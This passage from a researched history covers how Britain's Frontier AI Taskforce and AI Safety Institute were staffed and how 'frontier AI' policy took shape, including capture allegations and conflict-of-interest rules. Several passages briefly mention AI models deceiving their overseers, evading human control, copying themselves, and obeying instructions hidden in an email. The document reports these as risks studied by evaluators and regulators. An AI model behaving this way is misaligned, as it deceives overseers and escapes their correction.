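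CSER's profile page *David Krueger* describes him as a research affiliate whose work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He also had connections to FHI. Evans (2017), *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, the slides for a talk by FHI's Owain Evans, lists Krueger as a collaborator. But Krueger's concern seems to predate these affiliations. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and concluded that deep learning might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He was already worried about extinction when he went to study under Bengio. He hoped the experts would have good reasons to be calm, but found that almost none of them had thought about the risk.

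Gal led the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, which was separate from FHI, and the government listed no FHI post for him. He did connect Oxford to AISI through a student. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's work on attacking and repairing models' safeguards, is one of his doctoral students, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. Davies was already part of the wider field, having founded a student AI safety group at Harvard, but he too joined the government without first being at FHI.

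The researchers' closest ties to one another were in Montreal. Bengio founded Mila, the city's AI institute, where Krueger was his student. Rajkumar was a researcher at Mila before Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. Krueger and Rajkumar also co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* with 20 others, and CSER links to the paper from Krueger's profile. Three of the five AI researchers in the September report had therefore been at Mila, and only two had a formal tie to any of the centers.

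Rajkumar deserves more attention than his junior post suggests, because he was working for Donelan before Sunak changed course in June. Hogarth wrote that he had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. When he left the civil service, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) also called him a leading figure behind the summit. It said he had been an adviser for two years, which would mean he started some months before April 2023, the date Hogarth gives. Hogarth says Donelan recruited Rajkumar, whose advice to her isn't public. His known links to GovAI came later. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has more than thirty authors, including Rajkumar and GovAI's Markus Anderljung, Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim, according to Mila's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*.

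### Jade Leung and the later arrivals

Jade Leung took the clearest path from a center into the British state. She helped found GovAI and led its research and partnerships while it was still part of FHI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. BusinessCloud dates her time there to 2017–2020. She then led OpenAI's work on AGI governance, including regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its second report, on 30 October 2023, that she had joined. Hogarth recommended her Oxford doctoral thesis to the report's readers.

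Leung, who had helped to start one of the centers, was hired under a Conservative government. By May 2024 she was chief technology officer, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In August 2025 the Labour government made her the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to Keir Starmer and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She replaced Clifford and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. GovAI still lists her as an affiliate and as a co-author of research papers on regulating frontier AI and on testing models for extreme risks.

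The government never presented her as a GovAI appointment, though. Hogarth described her as joining from OpenAI, and Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, also emphasized OpenAI. By the time she joined the Taskforce, she had spent about as long there as at GovAI. GovAI had trained her and published her early work, but her time at OpenAI made her an especially sought-after recruit. She joined the Taskforce four months after Sunak's June speeches, so her work there may explain much of what the institute became, but not why Downing Street turned to AI safety.

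Leung gave her own reasons to Perrigo of TIME, who reported that she had taken a large pay cut. She wanted a "public interest body", outside the companies that build powerful models, to make decisions about them. This is close to what GovAI's researchers had argued, and also what one would expect a new public official to say about her employer.

At the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024, the government announced grants for research on protecting society from harms such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Shahar Avin joined AISI on secondment from CSER to lead the program with Chris Summerfield, according to CSER's *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme*. Avin was a senior research associate at the center and had been a lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, according to the University of Cambridge's *Shahar Avin*. His is the only secondment from a center to the Taskforce or AISI in the public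 accounts of their staff. The program focused on society's resilience rather than on whether an AI system could escape human control.

Most of AISI's early scientific leaders came from elsewhere. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind since it was a small startup, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted that the government would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives coordination, which he considered important and short of resources, as a reason to move into government.

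Hogarth announced two departures in the same report. Krueger was going back to academia and advocacy after six months, and later returned to Montreal as a professor, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had hired in October for her expertise in social harms, would not continue as a research director. Hogarth said they would find other ways to work together, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. This left Irving, Summerfield, Gal and Leung in charge of research. Two had come from AI companies and two from Oxford departments, and only Leung had worked at an existential-risk research center.

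### Researchers and partner organizations

In September, Hogarth named five earlier employers of his research staff. Two were the companies DeepMind and Microsoft, and three were American AI safety organizations: Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement. He measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June, all Rajkumar's, to 50 in September, 150 in October and 168 in January. This crude measure leaves out experience in medicine, law and social science, and Hogarth didn't explain what counted as frontier work.

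The partner organizations are a better guide to whom the Taskforce consulted. By 30 October there were eleven:

- ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research worked on dangers from advanced models themselves. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt, and Apollo studied whether models could deceive the people overseeing them.
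- Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, Gryphon Scientific on biosecurity, and the research organization RAND also took part in assessing frontier risks.
- Faculty and Advai were British AI companies.
- The Collective Intelligence Project worked on public participation in technology, and its founders Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang joined the Taskforce on secondment to design evaluations of social effects. OpenMined built software for giving outsiders safe access to models and data.

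FHI, CSER and GovAI were not among the Taskforce's named partners. By February 2024 Hogarth counted more than twenty partners, and the three he added by name, Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, were not existential-risk centers either. The Taskforce needed people who could run experiments on large models, while the Oxford and Cambridge centers had mostly written about them. The centers' links to the Taskforce are easier to find among individual researchers. As an example of recent research by his team and partners, Hogarth linked to a paper on the website of Owain Evans, Krueger's former collaborator at FHI.

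Hogarth wrote in October that he could not match the companies' pay and so competed on "mission". He also thanked an "emerging international network" of people who took the technology seriously. Some had urged colleagues to join, and others had used their goodwill with company leaders on the Taskforce's behalf. A job that pays a fraction of the market rate and is about the dangers of AI will mostly attract people who already worry about those dangers, so the staff could lean toward effective altruism's priorities without anyone in the movement planning it.

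### The charge of capture

In a September 2023 Politico article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", Laurie Clarke charged that effective altruists favor policy on "the distant future rather than the here-and-now". She added that they broadly believe in pursuing superintelligence "at all costs". *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* (2023), a forum post, reproduces the passage.

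In October The Citizens, a British journalism nonprofit, made a more detailed case against four people and blamed the "combined influence" of large technology companies and effective altruism. It alleged that established companies talked about catastrophe because doing so distracted from present harms and helped them shut out competitors. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* carried the same investigation, so the two are one source. By December, Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) had attributed the shift to fringe ideologies and billionaires' money and concluded that "the weirdos have captured Westminster".

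The Citizens' strongest evidence was about Christiano. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. He was also living with the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, according to The Citizens, which linked to the foundation's own disclosure. Karnofsky later advised ARC, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, was the first partner Hogarth named. Christiano therefore had ties to the movement and its main funder, and the Taskforce had a possible conflict of interest because one of its advisers had co-founded one of its partners. It isn't public whether he had any say in choosing ARC Evals. Few organizations had tested models for dangerous behavior by then, so the Taskforce might well have chosen it anyway. Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and got no answer.

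The case against Krueger was about grants. The Citizens listed five, totalling $2.34 million, from bodies close to effective altruism. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about that sum, but $200,000 of it, from the Long-Term Future Fund, was for computing resources for his research group at Cambridge, according to ARM Fund's *David Krueger*. The larger grants probably paid for research as well. The grants do support the weaker claim that much of the money for his work came from the movement's funders. The Citizens also reported that he had helped to secure a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila. Open Philanthropy is the shared funder in Bengio's row of the table.

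The Citizens had a less convincing case against Bengio. Google had given Mila $10 million in three grants since 2016, and a company that bought his startup also did business with British departments. But many leading university AI laboratories take industry money, and The Citizens did not identify any advice from Bengio that favored Google. Clifford's connection was closer, since DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, the investment company that Clifford had co-founded and was on leave from. Their investment tied him to an AI company's founders, but not to the movement or the centers.

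The investigators did not mention FHI, CSER or GovAI. They missed Christiano's title at FHI and Krueger's affiliation with CSER, and left out Leung, whose link to a center is stronger than either of theirs. They also did not consider the rest of the board. Three of its seven members were security officials, and Hogarth's first report reflects their priorities. In it he wrote about cyberattacks and biological threats, and did not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Politico's contrast between the distant future and the here-and-now does not fit this program well, although critics could fairly answer that bias and fraud were doing more damage in 2023 than AI-designed pathogens.

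Clarke's remark about pursuing superintelligence at all costs is even less accurate for these people. Krueger had made preventing extinction his life's work, and Hogarth had publicly asked for a slowdown.

Byline Times printed no reply from any of the four, and DSIT did not respond to its request for comment. The fullest rebuttal from people sympathetic to the Taskforce was the forum post by a researcher connected with the think tank Convergence Analysis. The researcher "strongly" disagreed with Politico and had the opposite complaint, that neither the Taskforce nor the summit plans addressed existential risk.

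Hogarth faced related criticism at a House of Lords hearing on 12 September, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Baroness Harding objected that the advisory board included no ethicist or civil society representative, and that he seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force". Hogarth asked for patience after eleven weeks, said that more members would follow, and cited Stokes-Lampard as an example of a different perspective. He said that the national security risks had to come first, and called this "a sequencing challenge". At that point he had recruited ten people with real frontier expertise, whom companies would pay ten times as much.

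Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and a former member of the government's AI Council, told the same hearing that he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth spoke of a lack of expertise in government. Lawrence had worked with government for seven years, and he pointed to the Alan Turing Institute and existing research programs. His objection is more damaging than most of the journalists' points because it identifies experts the new unit had passed over. Britain already had a large community of AI academics, but the government had given its newest and most prominent AI job to an investor who recruited from companies and safety organizations. Lawrence supported the Taskforce's general approach. Hogarth would presumably have answered that very few academics had worked on the largest models.

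### Rules on outside interests

The charge of company influence was strongest against Hogarth himself, who had invested in businesses the Taskforce might test, hire or advise on. He told the Lords that he and Sarah Munby, the senior civil servant at DSIT, had reviewed all his investments. He said that selling valuable shares to take an unpaid job was "reasonably expensive" and that he welcomed scrutiny once the sales were complete. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, one of the companies in Hogarth's portfolio, gave evidence alongside him and welcomed his appointment.

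Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, asked the department for details ten days later. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that the department was putting measures in place for each of Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings. She said that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and would not be published. Outsiders could therefore check little of the arrangements during the weeks when The Citizens was making its case.

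*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that officials found four of his holdings directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three, and also in Faculty, which officials had not considered in scope but which became a partner. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He kept his Stability AI shares under an arrangement that barred him from personally profiting from them. He also agreed not to share inside information or take part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. He continued to work at Plural, his venture capital fund, but would take no part in its investment decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope.

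Hogarth's terms were demanding, and the pricing rule in particular removed an obvious motive for helping Anthropic. But they couldn't remove his friendships in the industry or the outlook of a longtime investor in it. According to the first progress report, all appointees were subject to DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy. Byline Times asked the department what this meant in practice for the others, but it did not answer. The UK government published similar terms for one of Clifford's appointments, which barred him from procurement decisions and from changing his shareholdings without written permission.

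Later moves have made the charge about companies look stronger than it did in 2023. Clifford joined Anthropic in 2026 to lead its dealings with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He at first meant to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a plan that an MP called a "clear conflict of interest". Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he gave up the post on 7 September to keep his new job from becoming a distraction. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of anything improper.

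Sunak had also become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* states that the Cabinet Office knew of no specific information from his time in office that would give the company an unfair advantage. It also acknowledges that it was hard to show that everything he had learned was out of date. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise on specific British policies. Counting Logan Graham, who joined in 2022, three people who had shaped AI policy in Downing Street have now worked for Anthropic. The jobs that Sunak and his adviser took years later can't show what either man wanted in 2023, when Anthropic was a young company with a new London office.

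## How the term "frontier AI" passed from research papers into government use

On 7 September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth attributed the new name to the risks that more capable systems might bring, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology. Two months earlier, "frontier AI" had appeared in the title of a paper by researchers from GovAI, OpenAI and twenty other institutions. Because a phrase is easier to date than most ideas, the term is a good test of how much the government took from the centers.

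### The July 2023 paper

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They gave four examples of such capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" is important because they didn't think any model then in use was this dangerous. But nobody could reliably predict when one would be, so they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be.

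They gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly. Users find more after release. For example, they discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and obey.
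- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one is cheap. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

The paper called for oversight of AI development as well as use, because a thief could steal a dangerous model before its release. This conflicted with Britain's policy of regulating only the uses of AI. Two of the paper's authors, Anderljung and Schuett, had contributed to that policy in 2022.

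"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts, academics, companies and consumer representatives would develop safety standards. Regulators would gain visibility into AI development through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protections. Governments would enforce compliance by means ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licenses. A license could cover a model's release, as with new medicines, or its development, as with experimental aircraft. The paper argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, but it proposed reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

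Under their initial safety standards, developers would assess whether a model had dangerous capabilities and how reliably it did what people intended, and outside experts would check the results. The findings would determine how the developer could release the model. A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions would need no special restrictions. If an assistant could design a pathogen as dangerous as Covid and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Developers would also reassess models after release, perhaps every three months, because users might have found new abilities.

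Only four of the paper's 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, though people often call it a GovAI paper. Eight listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research lab of the AI company Cohere, and a ninth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The paper credits Anderljung and two OpenAI employees, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, with writing, convening and setting the direction. Shahar Avin of CSER and Jess Whittlestone of CLTR were also authors. According to a note in the paper, its authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim. Leung, Avin and a third author, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, later worked for the Taskforce or AISI.

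### From the paper to the summit

Two of the paper's authors overstated its role when they later wrote in Lawfare that they had "introduced the term" in it. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) traces "frontier AI" back to 2018. Sunak had also called OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "the frontier labs" in his London Tech Week speech on 12 June, some weeks before the paper came out. In its appendix, *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes an earlier definition from work on model evaluation by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The paper did introduce a proposal to make frontier models a legal category with their own rules.

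On 21 July the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, on GovAI's blog, that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. The White House text, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, limited any promise about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS (2023) noted that a recent paper with two CNAS authors had argued for regulating this category of system, but did not suggest that the White House had borrowed from it.

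Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body to share safety research and good practice. Their joint announcement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), gave their own definition. The British government used the term in the Taskforce's new name in September. It then defined the term for the summit in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and kept that definition when it updated the text as *AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 31 October.

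| Source | Date in 2023 | What makes a model "frontier" | Did GPT-4 count that summer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May | Close to or above the average of the most capable models, and different from others in scale, design or abilities | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July | A foundation model that could have severely dangerous capabilities | Probably not |
| White House | 21 July | More powerful overall than the current industry frontier | No |
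| OpenAI and three other companies | 26 July | Exceeds the most advanced existing models and performs a wide variety of tasks | No, read literally |
| UK government | By October | General-purpose, performs a wide variety of tasks, and matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes |

The government said its definition built on several used by "civil society and corporate actors", but named none of them. Its wording is closest to the companies' definition. Both include the phrase "perform a wide variety of tasks" and compare a model with the capabilities "present" in the most advanced ones. Neither mentions danger, which is central to Anderljung and colleagues' definition. The government also called the models "general-purpose", a term Anderljung and colleagues had avoided because EU lawmakers were using it for a broader class of systems.

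The main British change was to write "match or exceed" where the companies had written "exceed". No existing model can exceed the most advanced existing models, so on a literal reading none of the companies qualified for the group they had founded for developers of frontier models. The British version included the best models already on the market, which suited a Taskforce that had to start testing before the next generation arrived.

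The official definition is therefore at least as likely to have come from the companies as from GovAI, and its wording is more likely to have come from the companies. But the two sources were not independent, because employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had helped write the July paper. Some of its authors had preferred a definition based on pushing forward the limits of AI capabilities, roughly the one that the companies and then the government adopted.

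### Two hard cases

The choice of definition matters more in law than at a summit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, points out that terms like "frontier AI" can affect which problems governments take up and whether courts can enforce the rules. The two main definitions differ in how they treat narrow tools and aging models.

A program that only designs proteins is not a frontier model under either definition, even if someone could use it to make a toxin. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, and thought more targeted rules would suit them better. They knew that other researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to find more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules. They made one exception, for foundation models that someone could adapt to a dangerous narrow purpose. The government's definition excludes the protein program because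 it is not general-purpose. Officials did not broaden the term, but they added "specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities to the summit's agenda. In 2025, Ritchie and colleagues at GovAI proposed separate defenses against the risks from biological design tools.

The definitions differ on whether a model that was at the frontier a year ago still counts as frontier AI. Under the government's definition, GPT-4, which led the market in the spring of 2023, stops counting once newer models are clearly better, even though it is as capable as before. This assumes that "today's most advanced models" means the best models at any given time. If it means the best models of autumn 2023, GPT-4 stays in the category forever, and many cheap, ordinary systems will soon qualify too.

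Anderljung and colleagues count a model as frontier AI for as long as it could be severely dangerous, regardless of its age. An old model could enter the category if users gave it new tools or retrained it, and a model could leave if society improved its defenses. This definition is closer to the reason for worrying about such models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the related point that "frontier AI" is useful for discussing the most advanced models of the moment, but AI governance should not cover only those.

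Under this definition, a regulator would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules applied to it. The paper conceded that the definition was too imprecise for law. It suggested possibly using a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, instead. This was probably more than any developer had used by then, and would cost an estimated $100 million or more. A developer can calculate the figure in advance, and small companies and universities would be exempt. But developers learn to do more with the same computing power every year, so a fixed threshold would gradually let more capable models fall outside the rules.

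### Objections to the term and to licensing

Some critics object to the word "frontier." Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI'". Schneier on Security compared the metaphor to the land grabs and gold rushes of American history, in which the idea of open territory gave people permission to exploit and conquer. The comparison is a fair warning about how companies may want others to see their products. But it barely weakens the case for regulation, because Anderljung and colleagues could have made all the same arguments using the phrase "potentially dangerous foundation models" throughout.

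Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (10 July 2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive. He said they would concentrate power "in unsustainable ways" and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. He wanted openness and broad consultation, so that society could both guard against AI and use it for defence.

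"Frontier AI Regulation," the July paper, had acknowledged Howard's feedback and listed several of the same dangers. It accepted that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their control over AI, and that industry could capture its regulators. Its remedies included stronger powers against market dominance, public support for access to low-risk systems, and help for small companies with compliance costs. It called open release an important public good, but proposed delaying it for frontier models until developers could show that it was safe.

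These remedies only partly answer Howard. Subsidies may help a small company get a license, but they don't help a member of the public who wants to study or adapt the most powerful models without permission. The disagreement comes down to whether wide access to a dangerous capability would help defenders more than attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among their uncertainties. Their warning about capture also applies to their own paper, since a third of its authors had ties to companies developing AI.

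A further objection is that the approach would direct effort toward speculative national security risks, a worry that Ritchie and colleagues attribute to Helfrich, among others. Some of this dispute is technical. Several researchers had argued that sudden jumps in ability were a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improved gradually on a finer scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as when a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. No one knows in advance which finer scale would predict those results, either. This is a good reply for the purposes of regulation, because a regulator needs to know when a model will be able to help make a weapon, and a smooth curve that analysts can identify only afterward is of little use.

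Other critics say that speculation feeds hype and distracts from harms AI is already causing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead if people do it with humility and limit themselves to futures they can reasonably understand from current AI. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems and that frontier rules would complement this work, but they can't guarantee that ministers with limited time will do both.

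### What the government took up in October 2023

The government published its own list of safety measures on 27 October, five days before the summit. In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), officials set out nine practices for companies at the frontier:

1. Responsible capability scaling, meaning that a company decides in advance what level of risk would require extra safeguards or a pause
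2. Model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
3. Reporting and sharing information about models
4. Security, including protection against theft
5. Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
6. Ways to identify AI-generated material
7. Research on the risks of AI
8. Preventing and monitoring misuse
9. Controls on training data

This document contains the clearest evidence that the government drew directly on GovAI. The government thanked the center by name, along with CLTR, the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alignment Research Center and others. Those thanked had commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. FHI and CSER are not on the list. Officials also cited the July paper in a footnote, but only for the minor point that some training data may make a model more dangerous.

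All four of the paper's main safety standards have counterparts in the government's list. Officials recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities and controllability before, during and after training. They wanted independent evaluators to have enough time, permission to retrain the model, and access to versions without safeguards. Companies were to base release decisions on the level of risk and test again regularly after release. Officials also adopted much of the paper's proposals on visibility, suggesting, for example, that before training a frontier model a company should tell the government how much computing power it planned to use and why the risk was acceptable.

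These ideas could also have come from the AI companies, not just GovAI. The government acknowledged that many leading companies had already committed in July to six of the nine practices (items 2 to 7). The first item on the British list has nearly the same name as the "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic had published in September. Officials also showed the document to the companies before publishing it. The technology secretary had asked these companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on the day the document came out, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

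The government left out enforcement measures, proposing no licenses, supervisory authority or fines. It stated that nobody should read the document as policy "that must be enacted", and companies could choose the practices that suited them. The government adopted voluntary standards, which Anderljung and colleagues had treated as a first step that would probably be insufficient, but it said little about further steps.

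### Binding rules from 2023 to 2026

Sunak had explained his reluctance the day before, in a speech at the Royal Society. He said companies should not be left to mark their own homework, but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Ritchie and colleagues recount that he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements for companies developing powerful AI.

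Other governments went further. Around the time of the summit, President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs and safety tests for systems more advanced than any then in existence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU passed its AI Act in March 2024, with extra duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Act initially identified these models by a training threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested.

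The British position began to shift in February 2024, when Sunak's government said it expected every country to want mandatory measures for highly capable general-purpose systems "in time", though it kept its existing approach for the moment. CLTR replied that moving too slowly also carried considerable risks. Labour then won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This closely matched the July 2023 paper's proposal, both in its targets and in its assumption that most AI businesses would be unaffected. The new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation.

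The government had still not passed such a law when Ritchie and colleagues finished their history in 2025. They suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. Kyle, by then technology secretary, said the government needed "a sense of humility" in dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation. GovAI's researchers were still asking for legislation, now to create a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

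Britain most likely still had no binding law for frontier developers in the summer of 2026. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) reviewed what Andy Burnham had inherited when he became prime minister that July. They discussed data centers, public investment and AISI's tests of new models, but no frontier AI law or bill. Cavanaugh was then a fellow at GovAI and is unlikely to have overlooked one. They also reported that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year, and attributed this to the trust the institute had earned.

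## The government's October 2023 risk papers and the research they cite

On 25 October 2023, two days before it recommended safety practices to AI companies, the British government published three papers on why AI might be dangerous. It wrote them for delegates to the Bletchley summit. The longest has 279 notes, which list work that officials had read or were at least willing to cite. If the government had taken its view of AI risk from the centers at Oxford and Cambridge, their work should appear throughout the notes.

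### How officials made the three papers

The UK government's main paper, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper on what the most advanced models could do, how they might improve and what might go wrong. Officials named eight outside reviewers but no authors. Two of the reviewers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, already sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. Three worked for AI companies: Sara Hooker ran Cohere's research lab, William Isaac studied the ethics of AI at Google DeepMind, and Irene Solaiman worked on policy at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was well known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. Alexander Babuta led security research at the Alan Turing Institute, and John McDermid was a safety engineer at the University of York.

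Christiano's title at FHI was the panel's only known formal link to the centers. The reviewers also had limited power over the paper. The government said they had "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper did not represent their views or government policy.

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the first annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The Office said it had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The consultation began around the time ministers were still presenting the Taskforce as a program for adopting AI, though the Office didn't say what had prompted it. The acknowledgments name 50 people. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its head, Demis Hassabis, and five at the University of Edinburgh. Three had posts at the centers: Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield at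 CSER, and Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who also led GovAI's work on the economics of AI. Nobody on the list came from FHI. The Office called the annex "not a statement of government policy".

The UK government's second annex, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is a short threat assessment that looks only about 18 months ahead and excludes military uses. It draws partly on intelligence assessments and has no named authors, reviewers or notes, so outsiders can't trace its ideas to anyone. Its drafters used the intelligence profession's scale of probability words, on which "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, "highly unlikely" means 10–20% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. This makes its forecasts easier to check than most official predictions about AI. Like the other papers, it sets out risks and proposes no policy.

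### The argument of the main paper

Officials began with the growth in computing power used to train AI systems, which had increased by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade, mostly because developers were spending more. Training datasets were growing by more than half each year. Better algorithms were also roughly halving the computing power needed to reach a given result each year. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which let developers use the amount of computing power and data to predict how well a model will guess the next word in a text. But, as *Frontier AI Regulation* had also argued, particular skills were much harder to predict. The UK government therefore expected rapid progress to continue for several years and some new abilities to come as a surprise.

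It also described limits to this growth. By one note's estimate, a single training run would cost $150 billion after seven years if spending on computing power kept tripling every year. (Tripling the note's starting figure of $50 million for GPT-4 seven times gives about $109 billion.) To keep up the pace after 2030, developers would need budgets of this size and sources of data beyond the public internet.

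The next step in the argument concerns conditions that could make many different harms worse. Officials listed six:

- **Design.** People can ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything, so developers can't anticipate every use, and users easily get around the safeguards. Nobody knows how to specify complicated goals exactly, so developers train models on approximations of what people want.
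- **Testing.** Researchers can look inside a model or watch how it behaves. The first method had explained only a small fraction of behavior in toy models, and the second can't cover every situation.
- **Tracking.** A developer that lets people use a model through its own servers can monitor them and cut off access. Once it has released a model for anyone to download, it can do neither.
- **Standards.** Electricity and telecommunications have detailed safety codes, but AI had almost none.
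- **Incentives.** As with carbon emissions, much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people other than the company that made it. Companies in a race may also fear that caution will cost them their position.
- **Market power.** Training costs favor a few large companies, and an early lead may grow.

Officials then turned to particular risks, which they divided into three groups. The first, societal harms, covered false information, lost jobs and bias. The second, misuse, covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. The third was loss of control, which officials described as contested.

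They were fairly careful about the evidence. On biological weapons, for instance, they wrote that nobody yet knew whether a frontier model helped an attacker more than a web search did, because the studies hadn't compared the two. They also tried to bring together two groups of researchers who often criticized each other, by describing a biased model's discrimination as a kind of alignment problem, since its developers hadn't intended it. And they conceded that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years.

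The conclusion is milder than the list of dangers, since officials asked for more research and did not propose any rules. They also wrote that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits. Ministers had made much the same argument in April, but by October their list of things that might destroy that trust was far longer.

### Annex A's scenarios and its wording on existential risk

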